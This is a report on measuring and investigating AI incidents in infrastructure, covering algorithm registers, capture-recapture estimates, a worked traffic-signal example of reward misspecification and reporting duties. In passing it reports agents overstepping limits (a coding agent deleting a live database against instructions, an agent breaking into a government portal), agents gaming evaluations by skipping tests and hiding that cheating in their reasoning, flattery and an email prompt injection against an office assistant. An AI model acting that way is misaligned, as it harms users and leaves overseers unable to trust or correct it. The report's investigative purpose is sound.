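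The incident count is also incomplete, because NHTSA's looser reporting rules excluded some minor crashes in the second half of 2025. The change would need to have excluded about 740 incidents to explain the whole fall, so it probably explains only part of it.

Nobody publishes a measure of how much benefit scores, pump optimisers or warehouse vehicles are used, equivalent to miles driven for cars. The closest public substitute is a list of the systems in use.

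### Registers of government algorithms

A deployment register lists the AI systems or algorithms that an authority uses, whether or not they have failed. The Dutch Algorithm Register had 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, according to its *Dashboard* (2026), up from 1,034 and 471 in July 2025.

Amsterdam lists 69 algorithms, Utrecht 45 and Rotterdam 28. Dordrecht and Maastricht have joined but listed nothing, and Gouda hasn't joined. Asten lists 13, while Eindhoven, which is more than ten times its size, lists 6. Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms as Eindhoven, so the counts probably reflect how thoroughly each municipality reports its algorithms more than how many it uses.

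The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) measured the gap for national bodies. The auditors asked 70 organisations which AI systems they used or had used. All 70 replied, naming 433 systems, according to the full Dutch report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register. The figure is low partly because 167 of the systems were still experiments. But even if all 22 registered systems were among the other 266, the register would cover only about 8% of those.

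Some omissions from the register are deliberate. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that organisations need not register experiments that don't affect citizens or businesses, or systems whose impact is mainly indirect. The impact of software that sets water pressure or plans bridge maintenance could easily count as indirect, so even if every organisation complied, the register might leave out much of the AI in infrastructure.

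Other entries are late. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer in 2025 that the Tax Administration had dealt with 39 of its 84 algorithms in the register's second-highest category and published 35. The agency that pays childcare benefits was due to finish in 2026. The government also told the Tweede Kamer that it had asked its central audit service to test how complete and accurate the entries are.

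The Algorithm Register accepts simple rules as well as AI, so a scheme like Robodebt would qualify. One entry describes a decision tree that helps health inspectors choose which new care providers to look at first. The listing shows each algorithm's category, impact assessments and status, such as "in use". The template also has a field for how the owner manages risks, but none for incidents. If a city withdrew a biased model, the register might show only a change of status.

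Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has had a slower start. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. Councils don't have to take part. The template covers risks and how the owner reduces them, not failures that have already happened.

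The US federal inventory is larger, with more than 1,700 uses of AI by the end of 2024, but it excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, checked an earlier version in 2023, it found incomplete or inaccurate entries at 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported uses. The inventory also doesn't record failures of the systems it lists.

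Even a perfect register would be a poor basis for calculating incident rates, because it counts systems rather than how much they are used. Rotterdam's welfare model scored about 30,000 people but would be one entry, the same as a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits. A register is more useful for finding similar systems. An investigator who suspects a fault in one council's model could use it to identify other councils to ask, but nobody keeps such a list for private warehouses.

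### Counting the tools that agents use

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tries to measure the use of AI agents from public data on their tools. A tool is a function that lets an agent do something outside the model, such as read a calendar, send an email or make a payment. Stein collected 177,436 tools from two public platforms, all published between November 2024 and February 2026. They use the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. An automated classifier sorted the tools by what they let an agent do and what kind of work they supported.

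Stein estimated use from download figures, which were available for 42,498 of the tools, about a quarter. Tools that take actions, rather than just read or analyse data, grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. (UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting figure as 24%.) Software and IT work accounted for 90% of downloads. Servers each package one or more tools, and the number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 to more than 1,200 in a year.

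The study shows well which kinds of agent are spreading, and it was part of a trial with British financial authorities. But it can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Stein doesn't observe whether anyone's agent uses a tool after downloading it. A port that downloads a crane-scheduling tool once and runs it every minute counts the same as a student who downloads it and never opens it. If the port's engineers wrote the tool themselves, it won't be on a public platform. The AI company Cohere (2026) has since collected 696,291 tools from seven directories, and describes its count as a measure of what is available rather than what people use.

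### How closely operators watch their own AI

Operators know more than outsiders about how much they use a system. Whether they know how often it fails is less clear.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) presents expert opinion gathered for NIST. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts by theme. This method can identify problems but can't measure how many operators have them, and the report is mainly about generative AI.

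Several of the problems would also affect a factory. Logs are scattered across a system. Experts don't agree on what to measure, and one participant was unsure what operators planned to do after detecting an anomaly. Participants also complained of weak incentives to report incidents and too much reliance on the news.

Another problem is the lack of correct answers to compare a model's outputs with. If a model predicts that a pump bearing will fail within a week and a crew replaces it the next day, nobody will know whether the prediction was right. An operator that gets hundreds of these alarms a year could be preventing hundreds of breakdowns or throwing away hundreds of good bearings, and its maintenance records would look much the same either way.

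The Dutch audit is better evidence of how common poor oversight is, because every organisation replied. The organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. The auditors concluded that the government doesn't know whether many of its systems work as intended, and found that organisations have an incentive to classify systems as low risk. The audit still relies on the organisations' own answers, so it would miss AI that a department doesn't realise is in its new software.

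Nobody appears to have put the same questions to private ports, factories and waterworks. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and had 44 fill in a questionnaire, but the industry group consisted of 19 people from finance, consulting and technology. Even the professionals consulted followed incidents mostly through news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches. The questionnaire results are hard to interpret because the scale may have been printed backwards. The paper describes knowing which risks are increasing as one of the hardest tasks, yet in its table 10 of the 19 industry respondents chose the "easy" end of the scale.

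Insurers may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites two surveys. In one, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In the other, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between the results is only suggestive.

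For industrial equipment, the available figures are about cyberattacks. Robert Lee, whose firm Dragos sells industrial monitoring, reports in his World Economic Forum article that industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. But ransomware victims eventually learn of the attack from the ransom demand, and no such demand would alert an operator to an optimiser that is slowly wearing out a pump.

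### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method for this kind of patchy evidence. It starts with a question that always names the subject, the opportunity for harm, the harmful event and the period. For crashes, the question is how many incidents with injury or property damage automated vehicles have per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Stating all four parts prevents an analyst from comparing crashes in one year with crashes and near misses in the next.

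The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence.

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A figure read directly from an authoritative source | Crashes reported to NHTSA |
| 2 | An estimate built from several partial sources | Miles driven by automated vehicles |
| 3 | A range from experts | Cases where no public figures support even a rough estimate |
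| 4 | No estimate | Cases where the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Comparing the trends in use and harm shows whether each unit of use is becoming safer, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the weaker estimate. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true figure is 95% likely to lie between half and double the estimate. The analyst then simulates many possible values to see how often the conclusion holds. For automated vehicles, the simulation put 91% weight on exposure growing while the rate of harm falls. It used a factor of only 1.1 for the crash counts, which seems too low given that the reporting rules changed halfway through 2025.

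The fourth tier is the most unusual part of the method because it treats "we can't tell" as a finding. The paper applies it to wrongful arrests in the US after police facial recognition picked out the wrong person. The American Civil Liberties Union's list of documented cases has two in 2022 and two in 2024, but the AI Incident Database yields 6 for 2022 and between 15 and 71 for 2024, which suggests a steep rise. How much police use the technology is also unclear, because nobody systematically counts the searches that state and local police run. The last figures on how many cities use it are from 2020, when 54 of 268 sampled cities did. Mengesha and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the problem is getting better or worse.

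### A question about forklifts

The same steps apply to the forklift that failed to detect a worker. The question might be how many times per million hours of driving forklifts with AI braking in British warehouses failed to brake for a person in their path, in 2025 and in 2026.

A Tier 1 estimate of harm isn't possible, because British injury reports have no field for software and don't cover this kind of near miss. A Tier 2 estimate would need proxies. The Health and Safety Executive counts workers hit by moving vehicles, but estimating harm from that count requires the share of vehicles with AI braking and the share of accidents in which it failed, and neither figure is public.

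That leaves Tier 3. Suppose that experts give the following ranges for one year, all of them invented.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Forklifts with AI braking | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Hours driven by each | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total hours (exposure) | 5 million | 50 million |
| Hours per failure to brake | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures to brake (harm) | 5 | 50,000 |

The range for exposure spans a factor of 10, which is acceptable at Tier 3, but the range for harm spans a factor of 10,000, which puts it at Tier 4 and means the question cannot be answered.

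Data on exposure, measured in hours of use, would be easy to improve. Forklifts already have hour meters because their service intervals depend on running time, so a manufacturer could add up the hours of its own fleet and publish the total. Counting failures is harder because the vehicle would have to record each time a driver braked hard for a person the software had failed to detect, and someone would have to check those recordings.

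### Using the overlap between repositories

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many incidents nobody has recorded. Biologists use it to count fish. They net some, mark them and put them back, then net the same lake again. If 30% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish.

With incidents, each repository is a catch. Suppose that one has 60 incidents, another has 80, and 24 are in both. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The first repository contains 24 of the second's 80, or 30%, so its 60 incidents should be 30% of the total:

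60 × 80 / 24 = 200

Together the repositories have 60 + 80 − 24 = 116 different incidents, which leaves 84 that neither has seen.

The calculation assumes that being in one repository doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. That isn't true when both rely on the news. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably have substantially overlapping sources. The AI Incident Database also depends on what a few people read, since its top seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

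The next table shows how the estimate can go wrong. It divides the incidents by how much press coverage they could get.

| | National news | Local news only | Unknown to any newspaper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 60 | 300 | 500 | 860 |
| In the first repository | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| In the second repository | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| In both | 20 | 4 | 0 | 24 |

The totals for the repositories are the same as before, so the estimate is still 200. But 360 incidents were within reach of the press, so the estimate misses almost half. Both repositories find national stories easily, which makes the overlap large and the estimate too low. An analyst who noticed this could calculate each group separately and get the correct totals, 30 × 40 / 20 = 60 for national stories and 30 × 40 / 4 = 300 for local ones.

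That kind of correction doesn't work for the 500 incidents in the third column. Neither repository contains any of them, so the estimate would be 200 whether there were 500 of them, 5,000 or none. The parcel depot's torn conveyor might well belong in this column, along with most wrong benefit scores.

Missed matches have the opposite effect and raise the estimate. If an analyst failed to match six of the shared incidents because the repositories described them too differently, the overlap would fall to 18 and the estimate would rise to 267. The estimate could therefore be too high, but for a reason unrelated to the hidden incidents.

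Capture-recapture is more reasonable when both lists aim to cover every public item of one kind. For example, Cohere found 85% of the 56,053 servers in an earlier collection of agent tools, plus roughly 66,000 others. That overlap implies about 134,000 public servers in all, but gives no information about private ones.

### Records that don't depend on the news

Hidden incidents can be estimated only if one of the lists is compiled from a different kind of source. Suppose a second list, drawn from maintenance logs, includes a quarter of all 860 incidents, whether or not a newspaper could have heard of them. It would contain 215 incidents, including 15 of the 60 in the first repository. The estimate is then 60 × 215 / 15 = 860, which is correct even though the first repository is as biased as before.

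The estimate is valid only if the logs are as likely to contain an obscure incident as a famous one. If staff wrote fuller notes after accidents that made the news, the logs might include 30 of the repository's 60, and the estimate would drop to 430. Someone would also have to match the records by date, site and machine, and work out from the logs that AI was involved. The parcel depot's log would at least show that maintenance was postponed for five months before the belt tore.

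Injury records could serve the same purpose for accidents that hurt people, although most don't mention software. Insurance claims would add damage to property and equipment. According to Trout and colleagues, whose co-authors include people at several insurers, most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that weren't priced for it. They want insurers to build a shared incident database and to encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. These reports could establish that AI was involved, which is often impossible from press coverage and injury registers. But claims leave out near misses and losses too small to be worth claiming. And because a serious injury tends to produce both an official report and a claim, comparing only those two lists would again underestimate the total.

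Wrong benefit decisions cause no physical damage and usually lead to no insurance claim. A city could estimate how many there are by checking a random sample of its own files instead of using capture-recapture. If it re-examined 500 of 30,000 scored cases and found 20 wrong decisions, the estimated error rate would be 4%, or about 1,200 people, with a plausible range of roughly 700 to 1,700. These figures are invented too, but the method works even if nobody has complained, appealed or spoken to a journalist. To find out how many of the errors were due to the score, the city would also have to check a sample of similar cases that caseworkers decided without it.

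## What a report must contain to reveal an alignment failure

Most accident reports cover only who got hurt and what broke. An alignment failure, in which a system competently pursues something its operators did not intend, can cause the same damage as a dirty sensor, bad data or an operator's mistake. To tell these causes apart, an investigator has to know what the system was optimising and what it did.

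### A side street that rarely gets a green light

Suppose a city replaces the fixed timer at a junction with a controller that learns from experience, and rewards it for a short average wait across all vehicles. The main road carries 1,200 cars an hour, and a side street called Mill Lane carries 40. Each green light for Mill Lane holds up the main road and costs its drivers 12 minutes of waiting between them. (All these figures are invented.)

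If Mill Lane gets *n* green lights an hour, main-road drivers wait 12*n* minutes in total. Mill Lane's drivers arrive at random moments, so each waits on average half the time between greens, which is 30/*n* minutes. The 40 of them together wait 1,200/*n* minutes. The total for the junction is

12*n* + 1,200/*n*

and it is lowest when *n* is 10.

| | Fixed timer | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
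| Green lights for Mill Lane | 45 an hour | 10 an hour |
| Total waiting on the main road | 540 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Total waiting on Mill Lane | 27 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Average wait, all cars | 27 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Average wait on Mill Lane | 40 seconds | 3 minutes |

The controller has more than halved the average wait, but drivers on Mill Lane now wait up to six minutes.

Researchers have found the same problem in simulations. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control* (2021) warns that rewards based on queue length can minimise total waiting time while making some vehicles wait intolerably long. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a simulated highway merge in which a policy was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. The policy learned to stop the merging car on the ramp, because letting it in would have slowed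 the more numerous cars already on the highway.

One afternoon a driver on Mill Lane gives up waiting, drives through the red light and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. On a form like those in use or in draft today, the report might read:

> Collision at Mill Lane junction, 17.40. A car entered on a red light and struck a cyclist, who broke a leg. System: adaptive signal controller, version 4.2. Intended purpose: to reduce delay. What went wrong with the system: nothing found in tests of the signals and detectors after the collision. Likely cause: driver error. Action taken: none.

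Every entry is accurate, and nothing in the report would lead a reader to suspect the controller.

### The same report with eight more fields

| Added field | Entry | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, in the city's words | Shorter waits at the junction; nobody approved waits of several minutes | The city chose to put the main road first |
| Measure optimised, with results for each street | Average wait for all cars, down from 27 to 12 seconds; Mill Lane up from 40 seconds to 3 minutes | The software broke down |
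| Inputs | Detector registered every car waiting on Mill Lane | A sensor fault or bad data |
| Instructions and permissions | Controller may set the length of every red and green; the manual mentions no maximum red | A technician entered a wrong setting |
| Model and version | Version 4.2, also at 30 other junctions, with similar waits on their quietest streets | A defect in this one unit |
| Recent updates | Replaced the fixed timer on 3 March; no changes since | The long waits are older than the software |
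| Sequence of actions | Ten greens an hour for Mill Lane; light red for 5 minutes 40 seconds when the driver moved off | A momentary freeze, or a driver who had only just arrived |
| Human overrides | None that day; staff forced a green 14 times in the previous month, after complaints | Somebody was holding the light at red |

The results for each street are the most revealing entry. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a system optimises the reward its designers implemented, even if they intended something else, and advises logging the real measures of success separately from that reward. A broken controller would probably have made the average wait longer. Here the average improved while one street got much worse, which suggests that the problem is the measure itself.

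The entry on updates is needed because ordinary signals can also cause long waits on a street. In the simulations of *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), average waits under fixed signals stayed above 60 seconds on at least one approach throughout a 500-second test. A long queue is therefore weak evidence against a learned controller unless the report also shows how long people waited before it was installed.

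The city's objective is the hardest entry to fill in honestly. If the council had knowingly accepted six-minute waits on Mill Lane, the controller would have done what its operators intended, and the problem would be a questionable policy rather than an alignment failure. Few cities write down how long a wait they would tolerate, so someone would have to ask after the collision, when everyone involved has a reason to remember their intentions as sensible.

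From the second report, the city can tell that it should limit the length of a red light at 31 junctions. A two-minute limit would mean 30 greens an hour for Mill Lane and raise the average wait from 12 to 19 seconds, still well below the 27 seconds under the old timer. The increase can be smaller. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) simulated an eight-lane junction, where a controller that shared out the waiting more evenly raised the average from 421 to 427 time steps, or 1.5%.

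Even the longer report can't prove that the wait caused the collision, since some drivers run red lights after waiting only ten seconds. Counting how many drivers ran the red light on Mill Lane before and after 3 March would help.

### Tracing causes in AI agents

The signal controller has a single number to optimise. An AI agent built on a language model has instructions, tools and a long history of training, so there are more places to look for a cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows from the way aviation investigators trace a chain of causes, and groups the possible causes of an agent's failure under three headings:

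- **System factors** come with the agent wherever it runs. They include its training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a tool that doesn't work or a web page with false information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in what the agent did. It may have overlooked something, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a sound plan wrongly. The term does not imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

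Alignment failure has no category of its own. It would often appear as a bad decision caused by a system factor, such as feedback that rewarded the wrong thing. According to the paper, a misspecified reward could also count as a contextual factor, because an analyst might fix it either by redesigning the reward or by explaining the task better.

The paper separates what every incident report should contain from what companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it. A report should identify the exact model and system version, describe the tools the agent could use and include the less sensitive parts of its activity log. The developer and deployer should keep the complete logs, and the developer should also keep training records and a list of changes to each version. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows why the list of changes is useful. After an update made its GPT-4o model excessively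 flattering, the company could only suggest that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have combined badly.

Without such records, even a well-publicised failure can be impossible to diagnose. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories don't show whether Copilot failed to distinguish those instructions from its user's requests or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, two failures that would need different fixes.

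### What the Agent Incident Registry found

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, tried to record this kind of detail for events that were already public. Their registry requires an entry for the agent's role, autonomy and tools, what set off the event, what happened to any safeguards, and the supporting evidence. If the source doesn't give a detail, the entry is "unknown". The registry also separates harm that somebody suffered from demonstrations that harm was possible.

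By September 2026 the registry had 487 records. Of these, 92 described incidents with no attacker, and 87 of those incidents caused real harm. These records are the most likely to include alignment failures, but they also include machines whose controls failed. In one of the registry's cases, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. If the report had left out those instructions, the obvious explanation would have been that nobody had told the agent to leave the database alone.

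The number of blanks may be the most useful result for anyone designing a form. The agent's level of tool access is unknown in all 487 records, and in 390 the sources contain no information about what happened to the safeguards. Adding the right fields therefore achieves little if the people filling them in have only press reports and security advisories to work from.

The registry excludes conventional software that ranks people or decides eligibility, so a benefit score would not qualify. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives the company an interest in what the registry collects.

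### What the official forms leave out

The OECD's form is meant for anyone, including bystanders. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) starts with 88 criteria from four existing schemes, keeps the ten that appear in at least three of them, and adds 19 to cover other relevant details. Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, the submitter's details, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident.

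The submitter can choose several options for the relationship between the system and the incident. In the OECD's example of a "contributing factor", a traffic management system "incorrectly optimises traffic flow" and adds to congestion during an emergency, but the Mill Lane controller optimised its measure correctly. "Human error" might fit better, because it includes mistakes by developers whose system works as intended. However, a city employee who saw only the collision would probably choose it because of the driver.

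The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), the draft template for reports under Article 73, resembles a form for reporting a faulty appliance, with fields for the serial number, lot number, and software and firmware versions. The provider uses free text to describe what went wrong and, in its final report, the possible root causes.

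| Information | Agent analysis framework | Agent Incident Registry | OECD framework | Commission's draft template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Not in its list | Whether anyone suffered it, and the consequences | Mandatory | Tick boxes |
| Objective and measure optimised | In training records, on request | No field | Type of task, optional | Intended purpose only |
| Instructions and permissions | Prompts and tool access | Tools and tool access | Level of autonomy, optional | No field |
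| Model and version | Exact version | Vendor and target system | Optional | Detailed |
| Recent updates | Change logs, on request | No field | No field | No field |
| Inputs and sequence of actions | Activity logs, partly on request | Trigger and consequences | Free text; steps to reproduce, optional | Free text |
| Human overrides | No separate item | Whether actions needed approval | Level of autonomy, optional | No field |

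A careful provider could describe everything about Mill Lane in the free-text boxes, but a provider could also complete the form by writing "driver error". An authority with several thousand reports couldn't search them for systems that optimised the wrong thing.

Such a search would need to find cases like one in the European Commission's draft guidance, where a system ranks pipes for replacement using a variable that happens to correlate with a neighbourhood's ethnicity, and so delays safe water for disadvantaged groups. The template has no field for the variables a system uses. The guidance also describes an incident as an unplanned or unprogrammed deviation in performance, but the Mill Lane controller did not deviate in this way. Its definition of a malfunction, "not performing as intended", is more helpful if "intended" refers to what the city wanted rather than what the programmer wanted.

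Even a form designed specifically for infrastructure might not reveal an alignment failure. Agarwal and Nene's proposed scheme lists the causes of failure as misconfiguration, predictive maintenance errors, security vulnerabilities and human errors such as design flaws. A wrong objective and a badly placed sensor could both be recorded as design flaws, so the category alone would not show which had occurred.

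The OECD has a good reason to keep its mandatory list short, since a passer-by who saw the collision can't know what the controller was optimising. Perset and colleagues suggest that some regions or contexts may need additional guidelines, for example to get information about causes from people with privileged access. The eight extra fields could be mandatory for the company that built the controller and left off the passer-by's form.

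### When the operator has no logs

A small town may have no records for the extra fields. Its signal controller may keep none, or overwrite them every week. Companies can have the same problem. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

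The AI Act only partly solves this. Once its postponed requirements apply, *Article 12* (European Commission online edition) will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it lists minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems. *Article 19* (reproduced by activeMind.legal) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission online edition) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If a controller stores its log in a roadside cabinet that the town owns but can't read, the provider and the town might each reasonably argue that the log is under the other's control.

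Six months can also be too short a time to keep records. At the port where scheduling software postponed a crane's cable inspection for eight months, records of the first two months of decisions might have been gone by the time the cable snapped.

It makes sense for the provider to bear the main duty, because it designs the log, can read it and may serve hundreds of towns. For simple machines, storage costs are a poor excuse. A signal controller that recorded every change of light for Mill Lane, even at the old timer's pace of 45 greens an hour, would write about 790,000 lines a year. At 50 bytes a line, that is about 40 megabytes, less than a short video. Logs of conversations or of individual workers' tasks are bulkier and much more sensitive, so they need stricter limits on access and retention.

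The provider would then hold the main evidence about its own product, so the town should be able to get a copy without asking the provider to interpret it. The log also has to be stored with a statement of the controller's objective, because a list of light changes would show that the light turned green ten times an hour but not why.

### When the model explains itself

If an agent is built on a language model, investigators can ask the model why it acted as it did or read the reasoning it wrote before acting, but neither is always reliable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning included a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But it also cites evidence that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that models penalised for writing about cheating can learn to hide it. Matias and Zhang argue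 that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead incident investigators, a problem for which science has no reliable remedy.

A model's account of its actions is best treated as a lead and checked against records the model can't edit. If an agent reports that it completed a safety check, the log of the machine it was supposed to check should show a connection at that time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends recording each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, along with what the agent tried to do and any errors. Such records can establish what happened even when the model's reasons remain uncertain. To tell a mistaken belief from a badly chosen goal, investigators may have to rerun the same version of the model with one condition changed, which is possible only if somebody has kept that version.

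The signal controller doesn't explain its actions, so it can't give a misleading explanation. Its objective is a short formula that an engineer can look up. An alignment failure in a conventional industrial system may therefore be easier to diagnose than one in an agent, as long as someone checks the objective.

### How many alignment failures are on record

Most documented alignment failures come from research settings or from agents built on large models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising their developers, often by exploiting a loophole in the reward or breaking an intended constraint. Sixteen had not been documented before. Dharna and colleagues note that such stories mostly circulate informally, even among scientists, who are expected to publish. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests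 whether models exploit flaws in how a task is specified, using eight settings, three of them coding tasks. The clearest cases outside the laboratory involve agents, such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

The public record for ordinary industrial systems is much thinner. One of the better-documented uses of reinforcement learning in buildings is a pair of live trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites, along with difficulties in evaluation and in keeping the system within its constraints. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent only recommended settings to the existing controllers, and handed control back to them when it had no safe action. The survey does not count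 Google's better-known data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source.

Incident reports may show few alignment failures partly because few industrial systems learn from rewards and careful engineers limit those that do. But systems trained in other ways can also optimize for the wrong target, as Rotterdam's welfare model arguably did.

The Agent Incident Registry has 44 records of vehicles, robots and other physical systems without generative AI, 43 of which involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues place 36 records outside their classification of software-agent risks, and describe them as mainly failures of perception and planning in non-generative systems. The perception failures are more like a forklift not detecting a worker than a traffic-signal controller giving a side street too little green time.

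No port, waterworks or traffic authority appears to have published a case as clear as the Mill Lane example, with the objective, the measure and the results side by side. A city that already keeps detector logs could look for one by comparing the longest waits on its quietest streets before and after it installed adaptive signals.

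## Who should report, to whom and at what threshold

Some faults are too rare for any one site to recognise, however carefully its staff write their reports. In a hypothetical example, 500 sites use a scoring model with a defect that causes one wrong result in every 10,000 decisions, and each site makes 1,000 decisions a month. Together the sites have 50 failures a month, but each site sees only about one every ten months, and its staff will probably attribute it to chance.

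Over a year, about 30% of the sites would have no failures and 36% would have one. Even an operator whose site had three could not tell a defect from bad luck. This is the difficulty with diffuse deployment, where many operators use the same system and none sees the others' failures.

The advantage of pooling reports is clearest after a system changes. Suppose an update introduced the defect, and the old version failed only once in 20,000 decisions. The pooled count would double from 25 a month to 50. Chance typically moves a count of 25 up or down by about five, so anyone watching the total would notice the increase within a month or two. A single site would need nearly seven years of records to distinguish the same doubling from chance, and even then the evidence would be weak.

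Pooling reports can work even if most failures go unreported, as long as the reported share stays steady. If sites reported one failure in ten, the number of reports would rise from 15 in the six months before the update to 30 in the six months after, which is still easy to notice. But somebody has to know that the reports concern the same model. If a dozen integrators sell it under different names, each sees only four or five of the 50 failures a month.

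Most reporting rules apply to each event separately. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied eight criteria for escalating an incident to ten cases, including a wave of sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. The individual interactions in those two cases were too minor to qualify, and the cases met the criteria only because one rule groups incidents that share a root cause. That rule comes partly from the EU's DORA law, which requires financial firms to combine related incidents in the same way. None of the ten cases was industrial. A bank can combine its own incidents, but if related incidents are spread across five hundred separate sites, someone else has to combine them.

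Most of the detailed proposals are aimed at large AI laboratories. GovAI's September 2026 brief concerns frontier developers. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine American industries, and *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, both concentrate on advanced general-purpose models. An older proposal, Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), covers AI in every sector. It recommends three channels: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports of events outside the mandate, and reports from the public. Most later proposals keep some version of this hybrid.

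### The provider, the site and the people affected

Gailmard and colleagues would require core AI developers to report incidents, because they understand the technology best, and let integrators and users report voluntarily. This makes sense for a chatbot, because the developer often runs the service and has the logs. But in a factory, the firm that trained a recognition model may not know which vehicles contain it, let alone that one of them has hit somebody.

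Matias and Zhang were responding to New York's law on frontier models, but their proposal to cover the whole deployment supply chain suits a factory better. Each firm in the chain has part of the evidence. The warehouse operator knows about the accident, the integrator knows which component is in the vehicle, and the provider can compare the case with those at other sites.

A provider knows only about the incidents its customers report, and they may not contact it directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency (some told more than one). The poll covered consumers, but a warehouse manager is also likely to call the dealer who services the forklift. The duty to pass on reports therefore has to cover dealers and integrators, or many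 reports will stop with them.

Requiring deployers to report incidents has a precedent in medicine. According to Gailmard and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires reports about medical devices from the facilities that use them as well as from manufacturers and importers. Unlike a hospital, a bakery with one forklift has no compliance staff, so it would be reasonable to require it to report only what happened, when, and on which machine, and to leave the technical fields to the provider. Gailmard and colleagues suggest scaling duties to an organisation's size, technical skill and access to the model's outputs. Matias and Zhang want infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

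Several parties may then report the same accident, which makes accidents harder to count but easier to investigate. After a bird strike, for example, a controller may have seen the flock when the pilot saw only the damage. Wei and Heim describe a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere.

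Workers are often the only witnesses to a near miss, but many have reasons not to report it. Wei and Heim identify fear of reprisal as a main one, and note that it persists even when reports are anonymous. In a small depot, the shift manager could probably guess who had reported a forklift incident. Unions can help. The US aviation regulator runs some of its voluntary programmes with unions, and Wei and Heim count the near absence of unions at AI companies as one reason the aviation model might not suit those companies. Many ports, railways and public offices do have unions, so the model may work better there.

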